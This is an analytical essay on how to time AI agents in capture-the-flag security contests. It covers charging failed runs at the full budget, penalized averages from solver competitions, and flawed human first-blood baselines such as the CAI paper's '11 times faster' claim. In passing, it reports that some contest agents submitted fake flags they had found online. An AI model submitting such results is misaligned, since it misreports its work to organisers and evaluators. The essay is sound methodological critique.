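In the examples so far, every failed run lasted until the time limit. Suppose instead that the agent in the first example gives up on its failures after 12 minutes. Counting the time it actually used gives an average of 11.5 minutes per challenge and 46 per solution. Charging each failure the full 60 minutes still gives 47.5 and 190.

For an agent working through a queue, the actual time describes a failed attempt better, because the agent could start the next challenge at minute 12. Counting the full hour instead measures how much of it someone would have spent without a solution if no other challenge was waiting.

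As in ClawBench, agents can finish well before a generous time limit. In *Morpheus.AI* (2026), agents had four hours to build computer simulations of living tissue. The median run with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took 70 minutes, and only 4 of 225 runs reached the limit. If failures were counted at the full budget, a failed 70-minute run would count as 240 minutes, more than three times what the agent used.

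Hansen and colleagues count the effort that failed runs actually used, so their results depend on when a program decides to stop. They note that one can see this as a flaw, if stopping is a minor technical detail, or as an advantage, if knowing when to stop is part of what makes a program good. Knowing when to stop is surely part of what makes a CTF agent good, because an agent that recognises a hopeless challenge after 12 minutes is more useful than one that works on it for an hour.

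Counting actual time also has a weakness, because an agent that abandons every challenge immediately would have a total close to zero. Actual time therefore makes sense only alongside the score. Charging the full budget for each failure removes any reward for quitting.

Early stopping also complicates the statistics, because standard methods for censored data require a run's stopping time to be unrelated to how much longer it would have needed. Lotan and colleagues meet this condition by choosing the stopping points themselves. An agent that gives up because it is stuck violates the condition, since the runs it abandons are likely to be the hopeless ones. Treating them as ordinary runs cut off at minute 12 would make the agent look faster than it is.

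Evaluators must also decide which failures count. *Morpheus.AI* repeated any run that failed because of its own infrastructure, such as a test environment that did not start, and gave the agent a new four-hour budget. Runs that ran out of time stayed in the results. The campus agent's missing display doesn't clearly belong to either group, because the machine was working as its operators had set it up, but the agent could not have fixed the problem.

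### The case for and against the charge

The main argument for charging failures at full budget is that failing takes time. A competitor who works on one challenge at a time and spends two hours on a dead end has two hours less for everything else. Leaving those hours out makes an agent that usually fails look as fast as one that rarely does. *A practical guide to implementing zero-order-hold interplanetary trajectory legs* (2026) makes this argument about software that plans spacecraft routes, and counts failed runs in the total so that methods that fail often get worse results.

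This is a good argument for counting the time a single copy of the agent spent, but not for adding time it didn't use.

A common objection is that a person can drop a challenge and come back to it. The evaluators gave each agent one challenge at a time, with nothing to switch to, so part of the time charged for its failures comes from the design of the test. Tang and colleagues also describe people as good at recognising dead ends, while their agents often repeated the same failed approach. With Haiku 3.5, agents sometimes reread the instructions and started again, losing their progress.

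One argument for counting the full time budget when an agent fails is that human times also include the hours a team spent on challenges it later dropped. The person who wrote the campus challenges also reviewed some of the players' chat logs and found inexperienced players pursuing wrong ideas in much the same way as the agents. This justifies counting the time an agent wastes, but not making it waste more than it would if it could switch challenges. A fairer test would give the agent all the challenges at once with a single overall time limit.

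Another objection is that the budget is arbitrary. Medical researchers face the same problem, and *Estimating restricted mean survival time and expected life-years lost* recommends choosing the cut-off in advance and for a clinical reason. The length of a CTF sets a natural limit on the total time, but there is no such limit for each challenge. Fixing the budget beforehand prevents evaluators from picking a flattering one, but the result still depends on their choice. Reporting totals for several budgets would show how much the choice matters.

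Graham and colleagues object that an average of this kind gives no value to success, since a failure at 60 minutes counts the same as a solution found at the last second. They compare it with a calculation in which running time costs money and a solution earns money, and show that the two match only if a solution is worth nothing. Some researchers respond by counting a failure as a multiple of the time limit, and *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (Tornede, Gehring and colleagues, 2021) describes a score that uses ten times the limit. But Graham and colleagues consider the choice of multiplier arbitrary too.

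A score curve partly avoids this problem because its other axis shows the value of success in points. The problem applies in full once someone reduces the curve to a single length of time, such as "a fifth of the cumulative runtime".

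## When does the charge for failures change the ranking?

Charging each failed challenge its full budget is one case of a more general rule. Let S be the sum of an agent's times on the challenges it solved, and F the sum of the budgets for the challenges it failed. The agent's total is then:

total = S + k × F

Setting the penalty factor k to 0 gives solved-only time, setting it to 1 gives the full-budget charge, and setting it to 2 counts every failure as twice its budget. Raising k adds the most time to the agent whose failed attempts have the largest total budget, so two agents can swap places in the ranking.

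### Two agents and ten challenges

Suppose a contest has ten challenges, each with a 60-minute budget. Agent A solves four of them in 10 minutes each, and agent B solves seven in 45 minutes each. A spends 40 minutes on the challenges it solves, and the budgets for the six it fails total 360 minutes. B spends 315 minutes on the challenges it solves, and the budgets for its three failures total 180 minutes.

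| Penalty factor | Agent A, minutes | Agent B, minutes | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 315 | A |
| 1 | 400 | 495 | A |
| 2 | 760 | 675 | B |
| 10 | 3,640 | 2,115 | B |

The totals are equal when S_A + k × F_A = S_B + k × F_B. Solving for k gives the factor at which the agents swap places:

k* = (S_B − S_A) / (F_A − F_B)

In this example, the two totals are equal when the factor is 275/180, or about 1.53. A has the lower total when the factor is smaller than that, and B does when it is larger.

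B spends 275 more minutes on its successes than A does and gets three more flags, which is about 92 minutes per extra flag. When all the budgets are equal, the charge for each missed flag is always k × 60 minutes, and B ranks ahead of A once that charge exceeds about 92 minutes.

Dividing the total by the number of flags, as in the restart formula, can also change the ranking. At a factor of 1, A needs 100 minutes per flag and B about 71, so B ranks ahead even though A has the lower total. On this measure, the ranking changes at a factor of about 0.54.

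Doubling the budget has the same effect as doubling the factor, as long as both agents still solve the same challenges. With 120-minute budgets and a factor of 1, B would lead with a total of 675 minutes to A's 760. Shortening the budget, however, can change which challenges an agent solves. With 30-minute budgets, B would solve nothing. A would lead with a total of 220 minutes to B's 300 at a factor of 1, and by more at any higher factor.

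### When the factor makes no difference

An agent with both less solved time and less failed budget than another ranks ahead of it at every factor. When budgets are equal, such an agent solved more challenges and still spent less total time on its successes.

An agent that solves more challenges, and is faster on each one both agents solve, can still have the higher total, because every extra flag adds to its solved time. Suppose B solved A's four challenges in 9 minutes each and three more in 45 minutes each. B's solved time would be 171 minutes against A's 40, and A would have the lower total at any factor below 0.73. At a factor of 1 or more, B always has the lower total, because an extra flag never takes longer than its budget and a failure adds at least that much. Below 1, a challenge that an agent solves just before the budget runs out adds more to its total than one it fails.

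The factor also cancels out if two agents solve the same number of challenges with equal budgets. Their failed budgets are then identical, so the solved times alone decide the order. *Competition Report* (Rümmer, 2020) describes a tie-break of this kind in CHC-COMP, a competition for solvers, which are programs that search for answers to logical or mathematical problems. Its problems come mostly from checking software for errors. The solver with the most answers wins, and average processor time on the problems solved breaks ties. Leaving out the failures is harmless there because tied solvers have equally many of them, but it would matter in a comparison between an agent with four flags and one with seven.

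If the factor is very large, agents rank by the number of challenges they solve, and time only separates ties. With equal budgets, any factor greater than the number of challenges guarantees this, because the total times two agents spend on solved challenges cannot differ by more than the budget multiplied by the number of challenges. A much smaller factor is enough in most contests.

### How solver competitions count failures

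Solver competitions also stop every run at a time limit, and their organisers have dealt with this problem for decades. Many use penalized average runtime, or PAR, which is the total above divided by the number of problems. PAR-2 uses a penalty factor of 2.

*On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches* (Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues, 2022) lists several conventions. The SAT competitions, in which solvers try to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, use PAR-2. Two challenges for programs that choose among solvers used PAR-10. Various planning and constraint-solving competitions rank by the number of problems solved and use PAR-1 to break ties.

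The organisers of the 2009 SAT Competition asked whether speed can make up for a missed problem. In their example, which Graham and colleagues quote in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, one solver solves 100 problems in 100 seconds altogether. Another takes 1,000 seconds to solve the same problems but also solves one more. The organisers thought there was probably no single answer to which solver is better, and that it depended on what the user needed.

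A penalty factor does determine which solver ranks higher. With the 5,000-second limit of recent competitions and a factor of 1, the slower solver wins unless the extra problem took it more than 4,100 seconds. With a factor of 2, it wins however long the extra problem took.

### A shorter time limit and a different winner

Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, recalculated the results of the 2023 SAT Competition to see whether the winner came first because of the penalty factor of 2 and the 5,000-second limit. With the limit kept at 5,000 seconds, the winner stayed first at every penalty factor.

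The time limit mattered more. With the factor held at 2, the winner was best only when the limit was above about 1,000 seconds. Below that, the solver that had finished fourth was best. The third-placed solver led in a narrow range around 1,000 seconds, where all three were very close. A solver that does well on problems needing a long run loses its advantage when the limit is short, as agent B does with a 30-minute budget.

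The choice of limit doesn't always matter this much. In the competition that Rümmer describes, solvers had 1,800 seconds per problem, but in three of the four tracks the ranking hardly changed after 100 seconds of processor time, and few problems took more than 600 seconds. A 600-second limit would therefore have left the counts of solved problems in those tracks almost the same, though it would have cut the charge for each failure under a penalized average to a third.

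Some comparisons hold under any limit or factor. If one solver has solved at least as many problems as another at every time limit, and more at some limits, it cannot rank behind the other under any rule that gives more credit for earlier solutions and none for failures. Graham and colleagues found that the 2023 winner had this advantage over only two rivals, ranked 8th and 16th. It had nearly the same advantage over the 21st-ranked solver, which was ahead only for limits below about ten seconds. Evaluators could check this for two CTF agents by counting the flags each would have captured under every shorter budget. Solved-only time can still reverse the result, because it counts no time for failures.

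### A place lost to preparation time

*International Competition on Graph Counting Algorithms 2023* (Inoue, Yasuda and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which programs counted the possible paths through a network, with 600 seconds for each of 150 problems. The official ranking used the number of correct answers. When the organisers later rescored the contest with PAR-2, using the 139 problems that at least one program had solved, the entrant Drifters fell from fourth place.

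Drifters spent 100 seconds preparing for each problem. It solved 110 problems, five more than the next program, which saved it 6,000 seconds in penalties at a factor of 2. But preparation added 11,000 seconds to its time on the problems it solved. If the two programs' total solving times had been equal apart from this preparation, Drifters would have needed a factor of about 3.7 to stay ahead.

The organisers note that Drifters would not have used a fixed preparation time if PAR-2 had been the scoring rule. An agent with a dollar budget and nothing to gain from finishing early might also have worked differently if its total time had included a penalty for failures.

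### A ranking that stays the same

Chen, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems*, found that the ranking stayed the same when they varied the factor used to charge for failures. They compared three programs that work out the rules of a system by testing how it responds to events at different times. Two build a single model of the whole system, one organising what it learns in a table and the other in a tree. The third builds a separate model of each component. Each program had 300 seconds for each of 240 systems. The table program solved 89, the tree program 175 and the component program 213. The component program came first and the table program last at factors of 1, 2 and 10. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparison is robust.

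The solved-only times, which can be calculated from their averages, reverse the order. The table program spent about 1,743 seconds on its successes, the tree program 3,641 and the component program 4,962. The average time per solved system gives the same reversed order. The programs change places only at factors between 0.07 and 0.12, far below the three that Chen and colleagues tried, so their ranking is stable unless failures count for almost nothing.

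The results for smaller groups of systems are less uniform. The table compares the tree and component programs on all 240 systems and on three of the groups, each with 30 systems.

| Systems | Solved, tree | Solved, component | Seconds on successes, tree | Seconds on successes, component | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 240 | 175 | 213 | 3,641 | 4,962 | Component, above a factor of 0.12 |
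| More transitions | 23 | 26 | 1,036 | 606 | Component, at every factor |
| More states | 30 | 28 | 198 | 355 | Tree, at every factor |
| Longer time constants | 30 | 29 | 648 | 289 | Component below 1.2, tree above |

In the last group, the component program was much faster but failed on one system. At a factor of 1, it wins with an average of 19.6 seconds against 21.6, but at a factor of 2 its average rises to 29.6 and it loses. A CTF with 20 challenges is closer in size to these groups than to the full set, so a single failure can easily decide which agent ranks higher.

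### Counting wins instead of time

Amadini and colleagues describe a larger reversal, between two ways of scoring six programs that choose which solver to run on each problem. One score uses PAR-10 to measure how close each program comes to always making the best choice. By that score, a program called ASAP came first and one based on random forests, a machine-learning method, came last. The other score compares the programs in pairs on each problem and rewards the faster one. By that score, the random-forest program came first and ASAP came last.

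ASAP solved more problems, but the random-forest program was usually quicker on the ones it solved, many of which were easy. The random-forest program beat ASAP on 11,983 problems and lost on 3,618, and it stayed ahead even when time differences of up to 103 seconds counted as ties. Amadini and colleagues think it fair to call ASAP the better program, but also criticise the PAR-10 score because a single bad set of problems can dominate it.

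This reversal came from counting how often a program was faster while ignoring how much time it saved, not from the size of the penalty. When the first score was recalculated with a penalty factor of 1, ASAP was still first and the random-forest program still last. An agent could similarly look strong in a count of wins by beating human teams to most of the easy flags, even while failing the harder challenges.

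### What a flag is worth

Any penalty factor implies how much a solution is worth. As Graham and colleagues objected in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, a factor of 1 implies that a solution is worth nothing to someone who pays for running time. The same reasoning shows what value any other factor implies.

Solving a challenge in t minutes, instead of failing it, lowers the penalized total by k × budget − t. For the person paying for running time, it saves budget − t minutes and also earns whatever the solution is worth. The two agree if:

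value of a solution = (k − 1) × budget

With a 60-minute budget, charging each failure 2 times the budget makes a flag worth one hour of running time, and charging 10 times the budget makes it worth nine hours. Solved-only time makes a flag worth minus one hour, so capturing one counts as a loss.

In the two-agent example, the ranking swaps at 1.53, which corresponds to valuing a flag at about 32 minutes. Claude Code spent $15 an hour in the campus contest, and at that rate 32 minutes cost roughly $8. Anyone who would pay more than that for a flag should prefer agent B, even though A has the lower total under the full-budget charge.

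The formula also shows why the same factor can imply different preferences in different contests. With a factor of 2, a flag is worth one hour under a one-hour budget and four hours under a four-hour budget, though there is no reason to think a longer budget makes the flag more valuable.

A larger time budget can also lower an agent's penalized total. With a 44-minute budget, agent B fails all ten challenges, and at a factor of 2 its total is 880 minutes. With a 46-minute budget, it solves seven and its total is 591 minutes. Graham and colleagues note that penalized averages can fall in this way at factors above 1, because fewer runs fail when more time is allowed.

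The full-budget charge (a factor of 1) makes sense if the person waiting for a solution may have to stop at any moment up to the budget, with every moment equally likely. The chance that a solution arrives in time then falls in a straight line, from 100% for an instant solution to zero for one that takes the whole budget. Graham and colleagues derive this score, which ranks agents exactly as a factor of 1 does. A factor of 2 fits someone who has a 50% chance of getting the whole budget and a 50% chance of being interrupted at a random moment before it runs out. CTF players, however, know when the event will end and can divide their time among the challenges as they like.

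### Stating the preference directly

Graham and colleagues propose choosing a utility function, which gives the value of a solution at each solving time, and averaging that value over the runs. If a solution is equally useful at any time before a fixed deadline, the average is the share of challenges an agent solves by then. If its value falls gradually, faster solutions score higher.

Suppose a flag loses half its value every 30 minutes. In the two-agent example, A's four flags are worth about 3.2 flags at full value and B's seven about 2.5, so A ranks higher. If the value halves every hour, A's flags are worth about 3.6 and B's about 4.2, so B ranks higher. The ranking changes at a half-life of about 43 minutes. A half-life is easier to interpret than a penalty factor of 1.53, because someone who needs flags can say how quickly they lose their value.

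Utility functions also reduce the problem of censored times. If a solution would be worth almost nothing after the time budget runs out, it hardly matters how much longer a failed run would have needed. Evaluators can then estimate an agent's average utility accurately without knowing its average solving time.

The choice of utility function can change the results as much as the choice of factor. Graham and colleagues rescored the parallel track of the 2021 SAT Competition with several utility functions, and each gave a different top three. They also chose the best settings for one solver under each of four functions and evaluated those settings under the other three. In the worst case, settings chosen under one function lost 37% of the utility available under another.

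The main difficulty is choosing the function, since users may not know exactly what they want. Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown acknowledge this and suggest checking a range of functions. If the ranking changes within that range, a user can pick an option that is never far from the best. For someone who didn't know the time limit in advance, that option would have been the fourth-placed SAT solver, because the winner did relatively badly with short limits. The organisers of one optimisation contest let a jury decide instead of using a formula.

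CTF points show how much one flag is worth relative to another, but the rules don't convert points into hours unless a bonus or a falling point value rewards earlier solutions. Otherwise, an evaluator who combines an agent's score and time into one number has to decide how many points an hour is worth.

### The campus contest at a factor of 2

If the leading campus agent's four hours cover only its successes, it spent the other 10.7 of its 14.7 hours on failures. Multiplying the time spent on failures by a factor of 2 brings its total to 4 + 2 × 10.7 = 25.4 hours, longer than the 24-hour event. The total passes 24 hours at a factor of about 1.9.

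A factor above 1 adds time that nobody spent, like the penalty minutes in programming contests, so the 25 hours is more than the agent's actual running time. Such a factor can be useful for ranking agents, but the result doesn't belong on a chart of hours since the start.

The campus study's dollar budgets also mean that a higher factor can favour an agent that fails more often, which is the opposite of its purpose. Claude Code with the same model failed six challenges, one more than the leading agent, but its full-budget charge is only about 7.3 hours, compared with the leader's 10.7.

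Claude Code's solved time is at most about 5.2 hours, the higher estimate of its total runtime. Even if it were that high, the leading agent would have the lower total only at factors below about 0.35. At a factor of 2, Claude Code's total would be at most 19.8 hours, compared with the leader's 25.4. If both agents had the same limit in minutes, Claude Code's six failures would have added more time to its total than the leader's five would have added to the leader's.

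## How is human solving time measured?

The choices described so far affect only the agent's total, but human times also depend on when the clock starts and whose time counts. Published human times for individual CTF challenges range from ten seconds to more than 100 days, and difficulty explains only part of the variation.

### Four human clocks

The event clock, which scoreboards use, starts when a contest opens and keeps running whatever a team is doing.

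First-blood times usually run from the release of a challenge to the first correct flag from anyone. In a contest that releases every challenge at the start, this is the time since the event began. But Hack The Box, a website where people practise hacking all year round, releases challenges on different dates, and its first-blood times include any time before someone looked at the challenge.

Hack The Box also estimates difficulty from time on task, a measure that Petrov and Volkov adopted. The clock starts when a participant first downloads a challenge's files or launches its server, and stops when they submit the flag, so it includes any time they spend asleep or on other challenges in between. If a team downloads every file in the first minute of a contest, its times on task are nearly the same as its event-clock times.

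Researchers can avoid most of these problems by recruiting people and timing them as they work. *Think Fast* (2026), which compares language models with people on tasks of known length, uses times from ten cybersecurity professionals who wrote short commands. Their times ranged from one second to six minutes. Only 36 of the 127 tasks have a measured time. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) also recruited ten professionals for *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, and tested them alongside seven agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Both groups are probably so small because experts' time is expensive.

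| Clock | Starts when | What it counts besides work | Whose time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event clock | The contest opens | Sleep, classes, other challenges | Each team that solved it |
| First blood | Organisers release the challenge | Time before anyone looked | The fastest solver |
| Time on task | A participant first opens it | Breaks and later switches to other challenges | Usually the median solver |
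| Supervised working time | A recruited person starts work | Very little | A few recruited people |

### Whose time is it?

First blood is the fastest solve time among all the teams that tried a challenge, so it depends on how many teams tried. If every team has a 5% chance of solving a challenge within an hour, the chance that at least one does is 40% with ten teams and over 99% with 100, even though the teams are no more skilled.

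A first blood may not describe one person's work. Hack The Box's "machines" are simulated computers that players break into and then take full control of, and the site records a first blood for each stage. Different people often get the two first bloods. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* analyzed 423 machines and found 37 where the first blood for full control came no later than the one for breaking in.

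Averages depend just as much on who takes part. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports solving times by skill level for several challenges. On one, beginners averaged 3 hours, intermediate players 1.7 hours and experts 37 minutes. An agent that took an hour would be three times as fast as the beginners but slower than the experts. Times can also vary widely within a group. On another challenge, beginners averaged 5.1 hours, with a standard deviation of 6.9 hours.

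Petrov and Volkov dealt with this by recalculating their results with different shares of the top teams counted as experts. The human times changed, and so did their estimate of how long a task the agents could handle, though the estimate stayed within the same order of magnitude. This is a reasonable check, and it is easy to do with the full scoreboard.

### Eleven times faster

The claim that agents are many times faster than people comes largely from one comparison. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *CAI*, tested an agent built by Alias Robotics, a robot-security company where most of them work. The agent later entered the Dragos contest. They collected 54 exercises from practice sites and past contests. For each exercise, they compared the best human time with the time of the best-performing combination of model and agent design. The agent could call its model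 at most 100 times per exercise, while people had no limit.

The agent's times add up to 112,506 seconds, or about 31 hours. The human times add up to 1,278,068 seconds, or nearly 15 days. Dividing the human total by the agent's total gives the paper's headline figure of 11 times faster.

However, the two totals come mostly from different exercises. The table divides them into four groups, using the paper's results by exercise and by category.

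| Exercises | Agent, seconds | Human, seconds | Human time ÷ agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three "very easy" Hack The Box challenges | 135 | 816,120 | 6,045 |
| Robotics | 408 | 302,400 | 741 |
| Eleven Hack The Box machines | 97,414 | 58,207 | 0.6 |
| Everything else | 14,549 | 101,341 | 7.0 |
| All 54 | 112,506 | 1,278,068 | 11.4 |

The top two rows account for 88% of the human time and less than 1% of the agent's. The eleven machines account for 87% of the agent's time and under 5% of the human time. The ratio of 11 is therefore mostly the human time on a few exercises divided by the agent's time on different ones.

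The human times for the three very easy challenges are first bloods. One challenge, SpookyPass, has a first blood of nearly five days, and the agent solved it in 19 seconds. The other two are forensics challenges with first bloods of about 55 hours each, exactly one minute apart. Probably nobody looked at either for two days and then someone solved both in one sitting, since two separate puzzles are unlikely to need the same 55 hours of work to within a minute.

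First blood times can also be misleadingly short. A third forensics challenge, also rated very easy, has a first blood time of ten seconds, barely enough to open the file. Whoever submitted that flag may already have known the answer.

Excluding these three challenges greatly reduces the ratios. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the agent was 346 times faster than people across 18 Hack The Box challenges, but the figure is about 20 without the three. For reverse engineering, the ratio falls from 774 to 2.4 without SpookyPass. Across all the exercises, it falls from 11 to 4.1.

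The robotics figure also looks doubtful. It is exactly 302,400 seconds, or three and a half days. A measured time is unlikely to be so round, so this may be an estimate. Leaving out robotics as well lowers the overall ratio to 1.4.

The median of the exercise-by-exercise time ratios is a better measure than either 1.4 or a ratio found by removing inconvenient data, because no single extreme value can move it very far. The median ratio is about 4.5 in the agent's favour across the 18 challenges, and about 1.5 across all 29 Hack The Box exercises, including the machines.

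The paper also uses these first-blood times in its cost comparison, which values human time at about $48.50 an hour. At that rate, SpookyPass cost around $5,600 to solve, presumably almost all of it for hours when nobody was working on it. The paper's claim that the agent is 156 times cheaper than people depends on counting such hours.

### Where people were racing

People were faster than the agent on ten of the eleven machines. On Cypher, the first human took 17 minutes and the agent took just over two hours. The agent was faster only on BigBang, where it took 5 hours 56 minutes and the fastest person took 6 hours 16 minutes.

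Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think people compete much harder on the machines than on the small challenges, which makes the machines a more realistic benchmark. This fits how first blood works, because many people start on a new machine as soon as it appears, so little of the recorded time passes before someone tries it.

The machines are also harder. A player has to get in, look around and then gain full control, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the agent struggled with long sequences of steps. Their results can't separate the two explanations, because the harder exercises also had more reliable human times. Some Hack The Box exercises also required feedback from a person, so some of the agent's times were achieved with human help.

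### The failures left out

The paper doesn't explain how failed exercises count toward its totals, and the detailed charts in its appendix show only times. But a separate comparison of seven models on 23 challenges gives the time each model took on the challenges it solved in each category. GPT-4o solved no web challenges and its web time is 0 seconds, so failed runs add no time.

This can make a weaker model look better. On miscellaneous challenges, GPT-4o solved six in 136 seconds and was 23 times faster than people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved eight in 924 seconds and was 13 times faster, because the two extra solves lowered its ratio. On challenges that involve exploiting flaws in compiled programs, the model with the highest ratio, 47, solved only one challenge, and it solved the fewest overall. Claude solved all four that any model is credited with, and its ratio was 11.

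GPT-4o solved six miscellaneous tasks and Claude solved eight, with GPT-4o using 788 seconds less. If Claude's eight included GPT-4o's six, adding more than 394 seconds to GPT-4o's time for each of the other two would put it behind Claude. That is about six and a half minutes, which is not long for a failed attempt. The paper limits runs by the number of calls to the model, so it has no time limit to use as the penalty.

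The main comparison probably leaves out at least one failure too. Of the four hard exercises the paper lists, two are machines, which account for 37,800 of the agent's 37,935 seconds on hard exercises. The remaining 135 seconds match the agent's time on one forensics exercise, and the remaining 6,600 seconds in the human total match the human time on the same exercise. Neither total has any time left for the fourth hard exercise. Most likely the agent failed it and the paper dropped both times, though the exercise might have a different difficulty label elsewhere in the data.

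### A hundred days on one challenge

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) reports even larger differences. Its 70 challenges come from a site run by the security company Dreadnode, where players try to trick or break into AI systems. Agents usually solved a challenge in minutes, while average human times range from half an hour to 2,439.9 hours. The paper claims that agents were over 5,000 times faster on hard challenges.

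If the longest average solve time counted only time spent working, the five people who solved that challenge would have spent an average of 61 weeks on it at 40 hours a week. It seems much more likely that the clock kept running while they did other things, perhaps for months. The paper's main text doesn't define when the human clock starts or stops.

The averages also don't follow difficulty very well. In a series called "whatistheflag", 71% of those who tried the first challenge solved it, taking 85 hours on average. Only 56% solved the fourth, but they took 11.5 hours on average. A likely explanation is that many people opened the first challenge out of curiosity and came back to it days later.

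A few people who return to a challenge late can distort the average solve time. On another challenge, 148 people took 41.6 hours on average, about 2,500 times longer than the agents, which took about a minute. The human average would be the same if nine in ten people solved it in an hour and the rest came back and solved it after 17 days. The median would then be one hour, about 60 times longer than the agents' time.

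The agents' times also leave out a lot of work. Dawson and colleagues ran nearly all the models ten times on each challenge. A hard one called "turtle" took people 1,296.5 hours on average, while three models solved it in 0.3 to 18.4 minutes. But each of the three succeeded in only one of its ten runs, and its time counts only that run. Across the benchmark, failed runs used nearly six times as many tokens as successful ones.

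### Human failures

If an agent's failures count, a person's should too. A human solve time, whether it is a first blood, a median or an average, includes the solver's own failed attempts before finding the flag, but not the time spent by people who gave up. In *AIRTBench*, 90 people tried the challenge with the 2,439.9-hour average, and that average excludes the hours of the 85 who did not solve it.

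This can reverse a comparison. Suppose ten people try a challenge with a two-hour limit. Four solve it, in an average of 40 minutes, and six haven't solved it when time runs out. An agent solves it in half its runs, taking an average of 20 minutes when it succeeds.

| How failures count | Average human time | Average agent time |
|---|---|---|
| Left out for both | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Charged two hours for the agent only | 40 minutes | 70 minutes |
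| Charged two hours for both | 88 minutes | 70 minutes |

The agent is faster than the human competitors if failed attempts count for both or for neither. It is slower only if its failed attempts count and theirs do not.

When time is measured from the start of the event, a human team's score curve includes the time the team spent on failed attempts, so an agent's curve on the same chart should include its failed attempts too. For a single challenge, it is better to compare a human solver's time with the agent's time on a successful run, and to report both success rates.

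Failed human attempts are rarely recorded. Even a download log doesn't show whether someone worked on a file all weekend or closed it after a minute. Counting the full two hours for everyone who failed could therefore overstate the time they spent, as it does for agents that give up early.

### Human times that include AI

Recent human solve times may partly reflect players' use of AI. In the campus contest, Tang and colleagues gave the players the same models that powered the agents. Most contests have no record of AI use, so evidence of it has to come from changes in the results.

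*Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median time to the first solution of a hard challenge in picoCTF, a large annual contest run by Carnegie Mellon University, fell to 5 minutes in 2026. In the previous five years, it was between 40 and 340 minutes. The share of the field that solved a typical hard challenge rose from 5–7% to over 18%, and the top fifty teams all solved every challenge.

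A few teams with good agents, out of the 2,978 competing, could have brought first-solve times down to minutes. The higher solve rate is better evidence that the whole field changed.

Kearns and colleagues did not observe which tools people used, so they considered other explanations. They rejected easier challenges as an explanation because the 2026 set used kinds of flaws that had previously taken days to exploit. They also rejected leaked answers, because leaks in earlier years produced late bursts of solves among weaker teams, while the 2026 solves came as soon as the contest opened.

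Their argument against stronger entrants as the explanation is weaker. They point out that newcomers did much better, while returning players improved less than returning players used to. But they measured improvement partly by rank, and returning players fall in rank when newcomers get better. They accept that this explains some of the difference. Still, some entrants certainly used agents, because they wrote to the organisers after their agents had submitted fake flags found online.

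The change on Hack The Box was more gradual. *The Death of the CTF* reports that first-blood times for full control of a machine fell by about 16% a year between 2017 and 2025. The median for easy machines was 55 minutes before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 29 minutes afterwards. For the hardest machines, the median fell from over 15 hours to about 5. According to the paper, AI is the most likely cause, but the analysis shows only a correlation.

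If solve times fell steadily by 16% a year, they would roughly halve between the middle of the earlier period and the middle of the later one. For three of the four difficulty levels, they fell by less, between 27% and 47%. This comparison therefore gives little reason to think that the decline sped up after ChatGPT. More players and better tools could account for some of the decline, as they presumably did before 2022.

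Contest-wide figures have the same problem. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the median solve in one team competition came 13.8 hours after the start in 2026, down from 26 hours two years earlier. But the challenges, the entrants and their tools had all changed.

These trends affect the *CAI* comparison too. On its five easy machines, the first human solve took 24 to 41 minutes, which is closer to the median after ChatGPT than to the median before it. Some of the people who beat the agent may have used AI themselves.

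Human times from older challenges would avoid this problem, but models may have seen the solutions in training. Researchers who want unaided human times on new challenges probably have to recruit people and supervise them.

### What a usable record would contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, but its requirements for human comparisons would suit a CTF just as well. Evaluators following it should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the test conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences from the AI's test. If they summarise human results with something other than a mean or the measure used for the AI, they should explain why.

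First-blood times meet hardly any of these requirements. The number of people who tried, their qualifications, and their tools are often unknown, and the fastest human time is a different statistic from an agent's average.

For time comparisons, the record would also need to cover everyone who opened a challenge, whether or not they solved it. It should show when each person started, when they took breaks or switched to something else, when they stopped for good, and whether they used AI. If people and agents also had the same time limit, researchers could calculate the same average for both and count failures in the same way.

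Contest organisers can't easily watch thousands of people work, but they could publish more of the data they already have. The site behind *AIRTBench* counts how many people tried each challenge as well as how many solved it. For a player who didn't solve a challenge, the time between their first and last recorded actions, such as opening a file or submitting a wrong flag, would roughly indicate how long they worked on it. This estimate would include breaks and miss any work after the last action, so organisers could ask a sample of players how long they worked and use the answers to correct the estimates for everyone else.

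## Should parallel runs and repeated attempts count as extra time?

When an operator starts a copy of an agent on every challenge at once, the elapsed time is the length of the longest run. The sum of the runtimes still matters as a measure of total work.

### The sum and the longest run

The leading agent in the campus contest ran for 14.7 hours in total. If its developers had started all 17 challenges together, it would have finished when its longest run did. Tang and colleagues publish only average times, which give a minimum length for that run. The agent averaged 84 minutes on the five challenges outside the main categories, so its longest run took at least 84 minutes. If the reported four hours cover only its successes, its five failures averaged 128 minutes, and the longest run took at least that long.

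The last flag could have come sooner, because a failed attempt doesn't delay the others when each challenge has its own copy of the agent. The agent solved all three cryptography challenges in an average of 47 minutes, so the last flag could not have come before minute 47. If all the successes took four hours in total, the cryptography challenges took 141 minutes of that and the others took 99, so the last flag would have come by minute 141 at the latest.

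An operator can also run a few copies, each taking the next challenge when it finishes one. The elapsed time is then at least the total run time divided by the number of copies, and at least the length of the longest run. It is at most the sum of these two figures, because all copies keep running until the last challenge has started. The campus agent would have needed at least 7.3 hours with two copies and at least 3.7 hours with four.

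All this assumes that the copies don't slow each other down, but they might. Seventeen copies sharing the agent's 64-core server would have had fewer than four cores each.

Some agents also work in parallel within a single run. The agent that Lin and colleagues tested against professional penetration testers launches a background sub-agent whenever a scan finds something interesting, and sometimes runs several at once. Its costs and hourly rates imply 16 hours of running time, but the sub-agents' hours would add up to more, so cumulative runtime understates the work of an agent like this.

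### People work in parallel too

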